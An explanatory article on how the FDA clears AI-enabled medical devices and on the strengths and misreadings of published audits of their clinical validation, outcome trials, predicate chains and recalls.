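# Criticism of the evidence behind FDA-authorized AI medical devices

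## How the FDA clears an AI device and what it publishes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Since 1995 it has authorized a growing number that use artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning, including programs that check X-rays for a collapsed lung, software that measures the size of an organ, and scanners that use AI to remove noise from their images. The agency lists these AI-enabled devices on its website. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries in the September 4, 2026, version of the list.

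After authorizing a device, the FDA normally releases a short public summary that describes the device and some of its testing. Since 2021, when Wu and colleagues published the first large audit, researchers have read hundreds of these summaries and found that much information is missing. Some of the criticism is about studies that companies never ran, and some is about studies that they may well have run but that outsiders cannot see. To tell the two apart, readers need to know what companies must legally show and how much they must publish.

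### Risk classes and pathways

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for companies and its own reviewers, describes these classes. Class I devices need only general controls, the rules that bind every manufacturer, such as registering with the agency, keeping records and following good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device and can include performance standards or patient registries. Class III devices are those for which nobody knows enough to write adequate controls, and which either sustain life, are very important for preventing impairment of health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

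A new type of device starts in class III by default, regardless of its risk. Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route to market. It requires the company to provide evidence about the device itself that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective.

Under the 510(k) pathway, named after a section of the statute, a company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees that the devices are equivalent, the new device goes into the same class as the predicate.

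De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company must show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA then creates a new device type, and later companies can use the first device as their predicate. In a De Novo decision on February 13, 2018, the FDA put software for "radiological computer aided triage and notification" into class II (FDA, 2020). The device in that decision alerted stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain. Alshahrani found that 85 later 510(k) clearances used the product code that the decision created.

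The 510(k) test does not assess whether a device improves patient outcomes. The FDA relies in part on its earlier finding about the predicate, requires clinical data only where it thinks them necessary, and by law may request only the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence. As the radiology news site AuntMinnie explained in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, clearance means that a device is equivalent to existing products, not that it improves outcomes.

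The FDA can require more evidence when a company makes a stronger claim about its device. Its guidance gives the example of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue. If a company proposes the same kind of tool for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the FDA treats this as a new intended use that warrants a clinical outcome study and a PMA. The company is now claiming a benefit to the patient, not only an effect on tissue. For most AI software, companies make only the more limited kind of claim.

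### One X-ray program from submission to clearance

CXRDetectAI, from NeurocareAI in Prosper, Texas, checks adult chest X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse). If it finds either, it tags the image "critical" in the hospital's image system; otherwise, it tags the image "routine". It sends no alert, marks nothing on the image and doesn't reorder the reading queue. Radiologists can use the tags to find suspicious images and read them first.

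The FDA released its clearance letter together with the company's 16-page summary, and the two documents show most of how the device was cleared (FDA, 2026). The company chose Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage as the predicate because it looks for the same two conditions on the same kind of image. It then compared the two programs' users, image formats, types of notification and where the results go. The differences it found were small. For example, Lunit's program can also notify the technician at the X-ray machine. But both detection algorithms are proprietary, so the company could only refer to "assumed differences in the algorithmic components" and argue that these raised no new questions of safety.

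The company tested its program's performance on 839 stored X-rays from Segmed, a supplier of medical images. Three board-certified radiologists had identified an effusion in 247 of them and a pneumothorax in 190. The program caught 96.4% of the effusions and correctly left untagged 93.8% of the images without one. For pneumothorax the figures were 97.4% and 96.8%. The company's target was 80% on each measure, and the overall results exceeded it even at the lower end of the statistical margin. But the program missed the target on X-rays that showed an implanted or other medical device, where it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the images without an effusion. The company attributed this to hardware that looks like disease, and argued that it matters less because a clinician interprets every image.

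The company listed Lunit's results beside its own, and Lunit's were lower. Its program caught 89.9% of effusions, for instance. The two programs were not tested head-to-head, however. A summary that the FDA released in August 2023 for a rival program, qXR-PTX-PE from the Indian company Qure.ai, names the same predicate and gives identical accuracy figures for it, down to the margins of error. Both companies evidently quoted an older result instead of running Lunit's program on their new test images. Part of the gap could exist because one set of X-rays was easier than another.

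The test also did not show whether the program gets urgent images read sooner, which is its purpose. The special controls for this type of software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, list "triage effectiveness" among the details of performance testing, with improved time to review as an example. NeurocareAI timed its software (about nine seconds per image in the cloud version) and reasoned from this speed that specialists would have the chance to step in early. Its summary does not report when radiologists opened flagged images, with or without the program.

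FDA reviewers usually have questions before they decide. If a submission falls short, the agency names the missing information, most often about performance testing, and puts the file on hold until the company replies. The reviewers' questions to NeurocareAI are not public. The file number, K253751, indicates a submission in 2025, but the letter cites papers dated June 8, 2026, which suggests at least one later round. The company may have written the summary's long justification of weak subgroup results in reply to a reviewer, but that is a guess. On July 8, 2026, the FDA found the program substantially equivalent, which allowed the company to sell it.

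### Study types and accuracy figures

NeurocareAI's study was retrospective, meaning the X-rays existed before the study began. Retrospective studies are quick and cheap, and they let a company collect enough examples of a rare condition. In a prospective study, researchers fix their plan before they enroll patients or collect data, then test the device on cases as they come, including blurred images and unusual cases. A randomized study also assigns the device to patients or hospitals at random. For a triage program, half the radiologists might work with the program's tags and half without, and the researchers would compare how quickly each group reached the urgent cases, or how the patients fared. Only randomization deals well with the possibility that the patients who got the device differed from the others from the start.

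Most summaries that report accuracy use the same few measures, including sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a program catches, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. In Qure.ai's pneumothorax test, 201 of 613 X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The program flagged 190 of these and missed 11, so its sensitivity was 190/201, or 94.5%. Of the 412 X-rays without a pneumothorax, it did not flag 397 and raised false alarms on 15, so its specificity was 397/412, or 96.4%.

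Both figures depend on the cutoff the company chooses. The program scores each image and flags those above the cutoff, so a lower cutoff catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a random image with the condition scores higher than a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qure.ai reported an AUC of 0.989, which means the program ranked about 99 of 100 such pairs correctly.

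A radiologist can't tell from these numbers how far to trust a flag. In Qure.ai's test, a third of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and 190 of the 205 flags were right. At a hospital where only 1 X-ray in 100 shows one, the same program with the same accuracy would flag about 95 of the 100 real cases in 10,000 images, and about 360 of the 9,900 others. Roughly four flags in five would be false. This is one reason why it matters when a summary omits the make-up of the test set.

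### The public summary and the confidential file

The company, not the FDA, writes the 510(k) summary and may amend it until the agency decides. The federal rule, eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, requires enough detail to make the basis for the decision understandable. The summary must name the predicate, describe the new device and its intended use, and compare the two devices' technology. If the decision also rests on performance data, the summary must include a "brief discussion" of the laboratory and clinical tests, with a description of the people tested "where applicable", and the conclusions. The rule sets no minimum sample size and does not require the number of hospitals, the patients' race or the origin of the training data. It dates from 1992 and was last amended in 1994, a year before the first device on the AI list. Guidance, including the FDA's January 2025 draft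 for AI devices, can recommend more but does not bind companies.

A 510(k) application is much longer than its public summary. Single sections can run to 50 pages or more, according to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. The public can read that CXRDetectAI's maker supplied software documentation, but cannot read the documentation itself, the image-by-image results or the company's exchange with reviewers. On *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that holds the list, FDA warns that summaries leave out most of what an application may contain.

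So gaps are common. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, went through the summaries of 691 devices and found no study design in 323 of them and no sample size in 368. A blank of this kind can have four explanations:

1. The company ran the test and published it elsewhere, for instance in a medical journal.
2. The company ran the test and never published it, though the FDA may have seen the results.
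3. The company did not run the test, because the FDA did not require it.
4. Nobody outside the company and the agency knows which of these is true.

Information missing from a summary may have been published elsewhere. Lin and colleagues searched two literature databases and found related peer-reviewed papers for 272 of the 691 devices, or 39.4%. But a related paper may not contain the missing information, and a search can miss papers written before an algorithm had a product name. Someone who has only the summary usually can't tell whether the information exists. For example, the summary for CXRDetectAI gives no reading times, and the company may have measured them and left them out, or never measured them.

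### What is on the list

The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose maker never mentions AI. The agency calls the list incomplete. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, found no detail about the AI for 158 of 1,016 listed devices.

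Of the 1,614 entries that Alshahrani counted, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230, or 76.2%. Authorizations rose from 235 in 2024 to 335 in 2025. Each entry is an authorization, and a company that updates its product may need a new one, so one product can have several entries. The Israeli company Aidoc has 35 entries under six product names. Alshahrani grouped the entries by maker and name and counted about 1,195 separate devices.

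About a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list (399) fall under product codes for imaging machines such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners, where AI typically sharpens the picture, positions the patient or takes a measurement. In July 2025 Singh and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts devices by what the AI does. Carey reports in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* that they reduced 1,016 authorizations to 736 devices. The AI analyzes data in 85.6% of these devices and helps produce it in the rest, for example by enhancing an image. Of the devices that analyze data, 65% outline or measure something, such as the volume of an organ, and 12.9% do triage. Programs that detect a suspicious spot, diagnose a disease or do both make up less than 8% each.

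These devices can fail in different ways, so they need different tests. For a program that outlines an organ, a comparison with experts' outlines may be nearly enough. A study of a triage program should show that doctors get to urgent cases sooner, and a study of a program that predicts a future illness needs patients whose later health is known. A randomized trial of every noise filter in every scanner would waste money. Bill Lotter, the taxonomy's corresponding author, told Carey that he hoped the database would move the debate from validating AI in general to asking "for any given application what is the appropriate level of evidence". Some of the audits ignore these differences by giving a single percentage for the whole list, which counts a noise filter without a clinical study the same as a cancer detector without one, even though the cancer detector should have one.

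## How the devices were tested

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), Wu, Wu and colleagues described how companies had tested 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between January 2015 and December 2020. The policy brief covers their 2021 audit in *Nature Medicine*, which relied on the public summaries. They found only retrospective studies for 126 of the 130 devices. They also graded each device's risk from 1 to 4, following an FDA proposal, and found no prospective study for any of the 54 devices in the top two grades.

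They counted a study as prospective only if the company collected and evaluated the test data while the device was in use, which is hard to arrange for a product that hospitals can't yet buy.

The summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size. For the other 71, the median was 300 patients, which is enough for a rough estimate of overall performance. If 100 of 300 patients have a disease and the program catches 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89% to 98%. But if only 20 of those 100 are over 80, they are too few to show reliably how well the program works at that age.

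People often misreport what the audit found about test sites. For 93 of the 130 devices, the researchers found no public report of testing at more than one site. VentureBeat's *Some FDA-approved AI medical devices are not adequately evaluated, Stanford study says* claims that these 93 "didn't undergo a multisite assessment". Stanford HAI's own news story, *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?*, says many devices were tested at only one or two sites. But companies reported the number of sites for only 41 devices: one site for 4, two for 8, and more than two for 29. So 4 of the 93 were tested at a single site, and the number of sites for the other 89 is not public. Even the policy brief calls testing at a few sites "a prevalent practice", though only 12 of the 130 devices are known to have been tested at one or two sites, too few to establish that.

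Khunte and colleagues later found a similar pattern in summaries for imaging algorithms. According to AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, 33.8% of the algorithms had data from several centers and 2% had data from one. The summaries for the other 64.2% did not specify the number of centers.

### Moving a model between hospitals

The number of sites matters because a model can do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly elsewhere. Wu and colleagues measured this by training three models to find pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Each model used data from patients at a different hospital: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California, or Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested the models on patients from the other hospitals, and accuracy dropped substantially.

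Several of the same researchers ran a similar experiment for a study of how companies update their devices. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, gave these AUCs:

| Hospital that supplied the training data | Tested at Stanford | Tested at Beth Israel | Tested at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.851 | 0.830 | 0.823 |
| Beth Israel | 0.799 | 0.879 | 0.782 |
| NIH | 0.727 | 0.645 | 0.848 |

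The Stanford model's AUC fell only slightly at other hospitals. The NIH model's AUC fell so far at Beth Israel that it was closer to chance (0.5) than to its AUC on NIH patients. Retraining it on 5,000 Beth Israel X-rays raised its AUC there to 0.883 but lowered its AUC on NIH patients by 0.14. A company that wants to retrain an authorized device for each customer generally needs a new authorization, unless the FDA agreed to a plan for such changes in advance.

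In the original experiment, the models' accuracy also differed by race. On Beth Israel patients, the AUCs for white and Black patients differed by 0.024 with the model trained at that hospital, and by 0.043 and 0.109 with the other two. The gap was therefore 1.8 and 4.5 times as large with those two models, which the brief wrongly describes as a reduction in accuracy by those factors. The researchers attributed the differences between hospitals to patient demographics, but the experiment can't confirm that because the hospitals also used different X-ray machines and standards for reporting disease.

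The Stanford researchers built their own models instead of testing any of the four pneumothorax programs that had FDA clearance at the time. They used a standard design and trained each model on data from a single hospital, whereas a company can train on data from many. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence model for detection of pneumothorax and tension* reports an AUC of 0.979 for a model that forms part of an FDA-cleared product, tested on X-rays from 985 patients. The Stanford experiment is a good reason to ask companies for results from several hospitals, but it is weak evidence that cleared programs lose as much accuracy at a new hospital.

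### Missing clinical validation

A larger audit asked whether the public could find any test on patient data at all. Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, covered 521 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2022, again using public summaries. They counted a device as clinically validated if someone had tested its safety and effectiveness on real patient data, and stored data qualified. For 226 devices, or 43%, they found no published test of this kind. MedTech Dive reported that 144 others had retrospective studies and 148 had prospective ones, of which 22 were randomized trials. (These counts leave three devices unaccounted for.)

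The headlines *Nearly half of FDA-authorized AI tools may be ineffective* (Shryock, 2024) and *Nearly half of FDA cleared AI medical devices have not been validated* (Health Imaging) went much further, presenting a lack of published evidence as a fact about the devices themselves.

These 226 blanks, like others in the summaries, can have different causes. In Awesome Capital's *43% of AI Health Tools Fall Short on Public Data* (2024), a repost of a Medscape article, the FDA's digital health director Troy Tazbaz said reviewers consider "thousands, if not tens of thousands of pages" per tool, which can include patient data. But some companies probably ran no such test. Chouffani El Fassi told MedTech Dive that many of these technologies "legally did not need" validation data.

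Radiology devices made up more than half of the 226 devices, and most of those help hospitals store and send images. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Medscape that companies could test such tools "on data of cats and dogs and cars". An image archive may work well without clinical validation.

The count of 148 prospective studies should also be read with caution because the audit defined "prospective" broadly. A study qualified if doctors tested the device in patient care or if researchers collected the data after the study began. Chouffani El Fassi gave the example of a physician who uses an AI-assisted ultrasound probe on a patient and rates the probe's usefulness from 1 to 5. That would count as a prospective study, although it measures neither the device's accuracy nor the patient's health.

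*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's web pages and summaries for 903 devices listed by August 31, 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices and stated that they had done none for 218. The researchers found no information either way for the other 180.

The 218 devices are the best evidence in any of these audits that companies never ran certain studies, but fewer than 218 may have gone untested on patient data. Companies, researchers and the FDA use terms such as "clinical validation" differently. A company that reports no clinical study may mean only that it enrolled no patients, and may still have tested its software on stored scans.

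Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 193 had a retrospective study, 41 a prospective study without randomization and 12 a randomized study. The company did not describe the design for the other 259, just over half. The policy brief cited earlier has no category for unstated designs, so its count of 126 retrospective-only devices may include some whose design was not described.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a journal article about the language people use for AI, muddles these numbers. It states that the Windecker audit found that 44% of devices "had studies that were not reported publicly". The 44% appears to be the 218 and the 180 added together. If so, the article counts devices whose makers said they ran no study as devices with unreported studies.

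### Trials that measured patient outcomes

An AI device can be accurate on patient data without improving any patient's health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of benefit among all the AI devices that the FDA had authorized through December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%). Twelve had results in the registry and 12 had peer-reviewed papers. Three of the 1,357 devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness, readmission or quality of life. The study did not count accuracy or faster workflow as patient outcomes. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind.

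The method could miss many trials. The researchers used software to collect registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then searched the medical database PubMed for papers linked to those numbers. A company finishes its summary before the FDA decides, so the summary is unlikely to include the number of a trial that began after clearance. The researchers also searched PubMed for device and company names together with words such as "mortality", which could find some of these later trials. But they did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they could not open every summary. A broader literature search by Lin and colleagues found related papers for a far larger share of devices.

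The paper's abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table of study designs lists 4 of them as retrospective. A study of stored scans is retrospective even if the company registered it in advance.

The paper's table of 34 trials seems to omit at least one large trial. MASAI, which the paper cites, is a randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden. It used Transpara, a program that the FDA first cleared in 2018. The table lists no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States, though one trial has no known location. Adding MASAI might not raise the number of outcome trials from three to four. Its main endpoint is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. That rate reflects patients' health more directly than sensitivity does, but it doesn't measure deaths, and it's arguable whether it meets the paper's definition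 of major morbidity.

So "three" is best read as the number of outcome trials this search could find. The true number is probably higher, but outcome trials would still be rare unless it were many times higher.

Abulibdeh and colleagues illustrate the danger with two failures that are a poor fit for an audit of authorized devices. The Epic Sepsis Model, which ran in more than half of US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, agreed with doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. The paper states that hospitals adopted Watson after FDA clearance, but it gives no clearance number, and IBM appears never to have obtained clearance. The Epic model also appears to have had no FDA authorization when researchers exposed its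 failures. Many decision-support tools don't need clearance, as MedCity News pointed out in *FDA-cleared AI devices lack critical information on performance, equity*. Both cases show the danger of untested medical AI, but they provide little evidence about how well the FDA's process works.

The four audits also can't be strung together into a trend, because each one counted prospective studies differently:

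| Audit | Devices | Prospective studies | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 4 | Test data collected while the device was in use |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 148, of which 22 randomized | Tests in patient care, or on data collected after the study began |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53, of which 12 randomized | Designs stated in FDA pages and summaries |
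| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 | Registered trials linked to a device |

The list of devices grew from 521 to 903 between the second and third audits, but the number of randomized trials counted fell from 22 to 12. Since trials that have been run can't later disappear, the drop must come from differences in how the two teams searched for and classified studies.

### When stored scans are enough

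Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, think critics confuse how rigorously a company tested its device with how much of the test the public can see. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that people sometimes infer weak testing from what may only be weak disclosure. Diab and Lotter have experience developing FDA-cleared devices, so they know the unwritten rules, but they also have a stake in the answer.

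In *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* (SaMD is software as a medical device), Carey writes that, in their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites that took no part in training the model, and from patients who resemble the intended ones. Carey suspects that nearly all AI software for measuring things in images has been tested on clinical data, even where the summary doesn't mention it. Outsiders can't check this, because the proof would be in the confidential files. But if Carey is right, reasonable tests were done in many of the cases where the audits show blanks.

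Retrospective tests also have strengths. If a company wants to know how often its program catches a collapsed lung, and it has stored X-rays from several hospitals with a realistic mix of cases and reliable expert labels, waiting for new patients may add little. The Epic Sepsis Model had lacked an independent test, and when researchers ran one, past hospital records were enough to expose its failures.

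Cost is also a factor in how devices are tested. According to slides on the FDA website, testing a program on its own costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes months, while a reader study, in which doctors interpret the same images with and without the program's help, costs millions and takes years.

Most of these programs give doctors information rather than treat patients, so the benefit depends on what doctors do with it. James Zou, a senior author of the 2021 audit, wanted to know whether clinicians ignore an alert or rely on it too much. Finding out requires a study in which doctors use the program on real patients. Tests on stored X-rays don't show this, and neither do prospective studies in which the program runs silently in the background.

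An earlier generation of AI devices for mammography improved detection rates in clinical evaluations, but later studies found limited benefit to women. Wu and colleagues attribute this to changes in how clinicians interacted with the devices and to the move from film to digital images. Chouffani El Fassi saw a milder problem at Duke University, where he helped test an algorithm that detects worsening heart failure. The team ran a retrospective study first and learned that the algorithm's interface needed work only when cardiologists used it.

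This is a problem for Diab and Lotter's proposal, which would require prospective clinical studies for programs that interpret images autonomously but keep retrospective studies as an option for programs that assist radiologists. Being stricter with autonomous programs makes sense, since no doctor will catch their mistakes, but human behavior matters most for assistive programs, such as the old mammography software. Reader studies capture some of that behavior, though only under test conditions, where radiologists know someone is checking their answers and a missed cancer harms nobody.

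### Proposed study requirements

Wu and colleagues recommended that companies test at several sites and report those sites in the summary, that regulators encourage prospective studies comparing care with and without the device, and that policymakers require monitoring after a device goes on sale. The first recommendation would cost the least and would show how many sites were used to test the 89 devices for which no number is stated.

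Abulibdeh and colleagues want devices to be tested in a sequence closer to the one for new drugs. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied stored data and report the patients' demographics. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal clinical work, with safety and usability as endpoints. A trial at several centers would follow clearance, with at least 2,000 patients and outcomes such as death or readmission.

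The thresholds are not well supported. The paper defends its threshold of 500 participants partly by noting that 73.5% of the registered trials were smaller, which shows that the threshold would be demanding but not that it is appropriate. The right trial size depends on how common the outcome is and how much the device might change it. If 5% of patients normally die, a trial of 2,000 patients split evenly between two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%. Few diagnostic programs could halve deaths, and detecting a fall from 5% to 4% with the same reliability would take about 13,500 patients.

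The requirement is also very broad. The paper calls on the FDA to mandate advance registration of prospective trials for all class II and III AI devices before clearance, which would cover nearly the whole list, including noise filters. The paper does not sort the devices by risk class or by how independently they act, so its data can't show which ones most need a trial. It also acknowledges that companies revise software so quickly that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. A rule that required outcome trials only for programs that could change a patient's treatment would cost less and would still have covered the old mammography software.

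## Clearance by comparison with earlier devices, and the record of recalls

Companies seldom run outcome trials, partly because the 510(k) pathway rarely requires them. A company shows that its device C is equivalent to an earlier device B, called the predicate, and B may have reached the market through a comparison with A. If nobody tested A properly, neither comparison supplies the missing evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that such chains pass gaps in evidence from one device to the next. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, likens the pathway to a game of telephone.

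Small losses could also add up along a chain, even if every company tests its device. Suppose the first device catches 95% of cases of a disease, and the FDA accepts a successor that catches 93% because a difference of 2 percentage points seems negligible. If each of the next four devices loses another 2 points against its own predicate, the last one catches 85%. Out of 1,000 patients with the disease, the first device misses 50 and the last misses 150, though no reviewer accepted a loss of more than 2 points. A fixed minimum prevents this only if it is high enough. All six devices would have met the 80% target that NeurocareAI set for its chest X-ray program.

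### A heart program compared with a breast program

EchoGo Pro, from the British company Ultromics, helps doctors recognize coronary artery disease on ultrasound recordings of the heart at rest and under stress. The FDA cleared it in December 2020 by comparison with a program for breast ultrasound. In its summary, reprinted in Innolitics' *EchoGo Pro*, Ultromics gave the two programs the same intended use by describing both as machine-learning aids that help trained physicians analyze regions of an ultrasound image and sort them into categories. Although EchoGo Pro does not assess cancer, the FDA classified it under its regulation for software that assesses "lesions suspicious of cancer".

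The breast program, Koios DS for Breast, had two predicates of its own: ClearView cCAD, an older ultrasound program, and QuantX, which came through the De Novo pathway and so had no predicate.

| Device | Authorized | What it assesses | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantX | July 2017 | Breast lesions on MRI | Reader study on stored cases |
| Koios DS for Breast | July 2019 | Breast lesions on ultrasound | Reader study with 15 physicians and 900 stored cases |
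| EchoGo Pro | December 2020 | Coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound | Test of the program alone, and a reader study |

All three companies tested their own product on patient data, as the records in Innolitics' *QuantX* and its pages on the two later devices show. With the Koios program, the physicians' AUC rose by 0.037 on average, according to Innolitics. Ultromics checked its program against invasive angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries, so its results did not depend on Koios's findings about breasts. Ultromics' program reached an AUC of 0.927 on its own and raised the physicians' AUC by 0.054.

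Ultromics took its performance targets from its predicate, the Koios program. Its own program had to beat an AUC of 0.882, which was Koios's score on breast lesions and has no bearing on how accurate a heart test should be. Innolitics lists the target for physicians' improvement, also taken from Koios, as 0.034, slightly below the 0.037 in Koios's own record. The average improvement with Ultromics exceeded both figures, but its confidence interval began at 0.032, so the true improvement could be smaller than the predicate's. The program's sensitivity was 84.4%, with an interval from 73.9% to 95.0%, a width that implies only about 45 patients with the disease.

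A company can also reuse test data from an earlier version of its own product. According to Innolitics, when Koios added a thyroid function to its software, it tested that function on 650 new cases, but the entry for the breast function refers back to the 900 cases from 2019. Reusing cases saves money and makes versions easy to compare, but a company that does so repeatedly may end up tuning its software to them.

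### Where other chains lead

The preprint *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the chains of predicates behind 98 radiology programs for triage, detection or diagnosis that the FDA had cleared by October 2023. The 25 that help with diagnosis all go back to two devices: QuantX and OsteoDetect, a 2018 program that finds bone fractures. Yet 17 of the 25 look for breast lesions. OsteoDetect was the predicate for Transpara, the breast-screening program in the MASAI trial, and Transpara was then the predicate for about half of the breast programs. A later program for pneumothorax had BoneView, another fracture detector, as its predicate.

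Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatches among the 67 triage programs, which all descend from the stroke-alert software that the FDA authorized in 2018. But only 31 of them analyze brain images. If triaging a collapsed lung and triaging a stroke count as the same function, it is hard to see why diagnosing a fracture and diagnosing a tumor count as different functions. Moving to a new organ is dangerous if the company didn't test its program on that organ, and a map of predicates can't show whether it did.

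Some predicate chains begin with devices that contain no AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) studied devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from non-AI devices. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology. Kim cites WRDensity, an AI program from 2020 that assesses breast density. Its chain runs back through several non-AI devices to 1991, and the FDA has no earlier predicate records for it.

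Relying on a non-AI predicate looks worse for some devices than for others. If a company adds an AI noise filter to a CT scanner, the previous model is the obvious predicate, and comparing the two sets of images is a sensible test. A non-AI predicate is much less useful for a program that makes a judgment no earlier device made, because there is no earlier accuracy figure to match.

More recent devices mostly have AI predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) identified 141 distinct main predicates for devices cleared in 2024. Of these, 91 (64.5%) were on the FDA's list of AI devices. Since that list is incomplete, some of the other 50 may also contain AI. The median predicate had been authorized for only 2.2 years.

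A recent predicate can still be the latest in a long chain of devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had come through 510(k) and 4 through De Novo. Almarie and colleagues also found that just 14 predicates served more than one device, which they interpreted as a sign of rapid turnover. But they looked at a single year, so a predicate that one company used in 2023 and another in 2024 would not count as reused.

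None of these studies measured whether accuracy falls from one generation to the next. In the two cases described in detail here, EchoGo Pro and CXRDetectAI, the newer program had better reported figures than its predicate, though the two were tested on different patients. The drop from 95% to 85% is possible, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

### Tests that the rules require anyway

Defenders of the pathway can point out that many device types have special controls, which apply whatever predicate a company picks. For example, the regulation for QuantX and its descendants, 21 CFR 892.2060, as reprinted by Innolitics, requires a company to plan its performance tests in advance, to test the software alone, and to show that the software improves physicians' performance in the patients it is meant for. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with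 other diseases, to estimate accuracy for each group. So Ultromics could not lawfully have relied on the breast program's results and skipped its own study.

The same regulation doesn't require a prospective study or a minimum number of patients, and it concerns physicians' accuracy rather than patients' health. FDA reviewers decide what counts as "sufficient numbers of cases," and they accepted a study with roughly 45 diseased patients.

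It also requires the product's labeling, which includes the user instructions, to describe the test methods, the dataset and the results for relevant subgroups. A hospital that buys the software may therefore see details that are missing from the public summary. Youssef and colleagues found that 56 of the 98 programs they studied had no public explanation of how the company established the correct answers for its images. They searched summaries, product web pages and publications, so some of the missing explanations may be in manuals.

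Special controls leave gaps because many device types have none that deal with AI. Kim reports that the five largest product categories of AI devices, which contain nearly half of the authorized devices, have no controls relevant to AI. Testing for these devices depends on what FDA reviewers ask for. But Kim goes too far in describing 510(k) as a pathway with no testing requirements of any kind, since there are requirements for triage software and for diagnostic software under the regulation above.

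Kim is more persuasive about "same technology". Unlike two pumps built to the same design, two neural networks with the same design may behave differently even if they learn from the same data, because training starts from random numbers. In one experiment that Kim cites, researchers trained four copies of a network from different random starts and found that some of the features a copy had learned had no counterpart in the others. A company therefore has to measure its program's accuracy and can't infer it from a resemblance to the predicate.

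### Whether thin evidence leads to recalls

If poor testing lets bad devices onto the market, companies will probably have to recall them more often. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a faulty product, and for software the correction may be just an update. Windecker and colleagues note that FDA rules don't stop a voluntarily recalled device from serving as a predicate for a new device.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 79 came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6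 to 4.7). The researchers counted tests on stored data as validation and took their information from FDA summaries.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* restates this as a claim that devices "approved without clinical validation" are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. It drops the word "reported", which matters because an unreported study may still exist. It also changes odds to likelihood, but that makes little difference when recalls are this rare.

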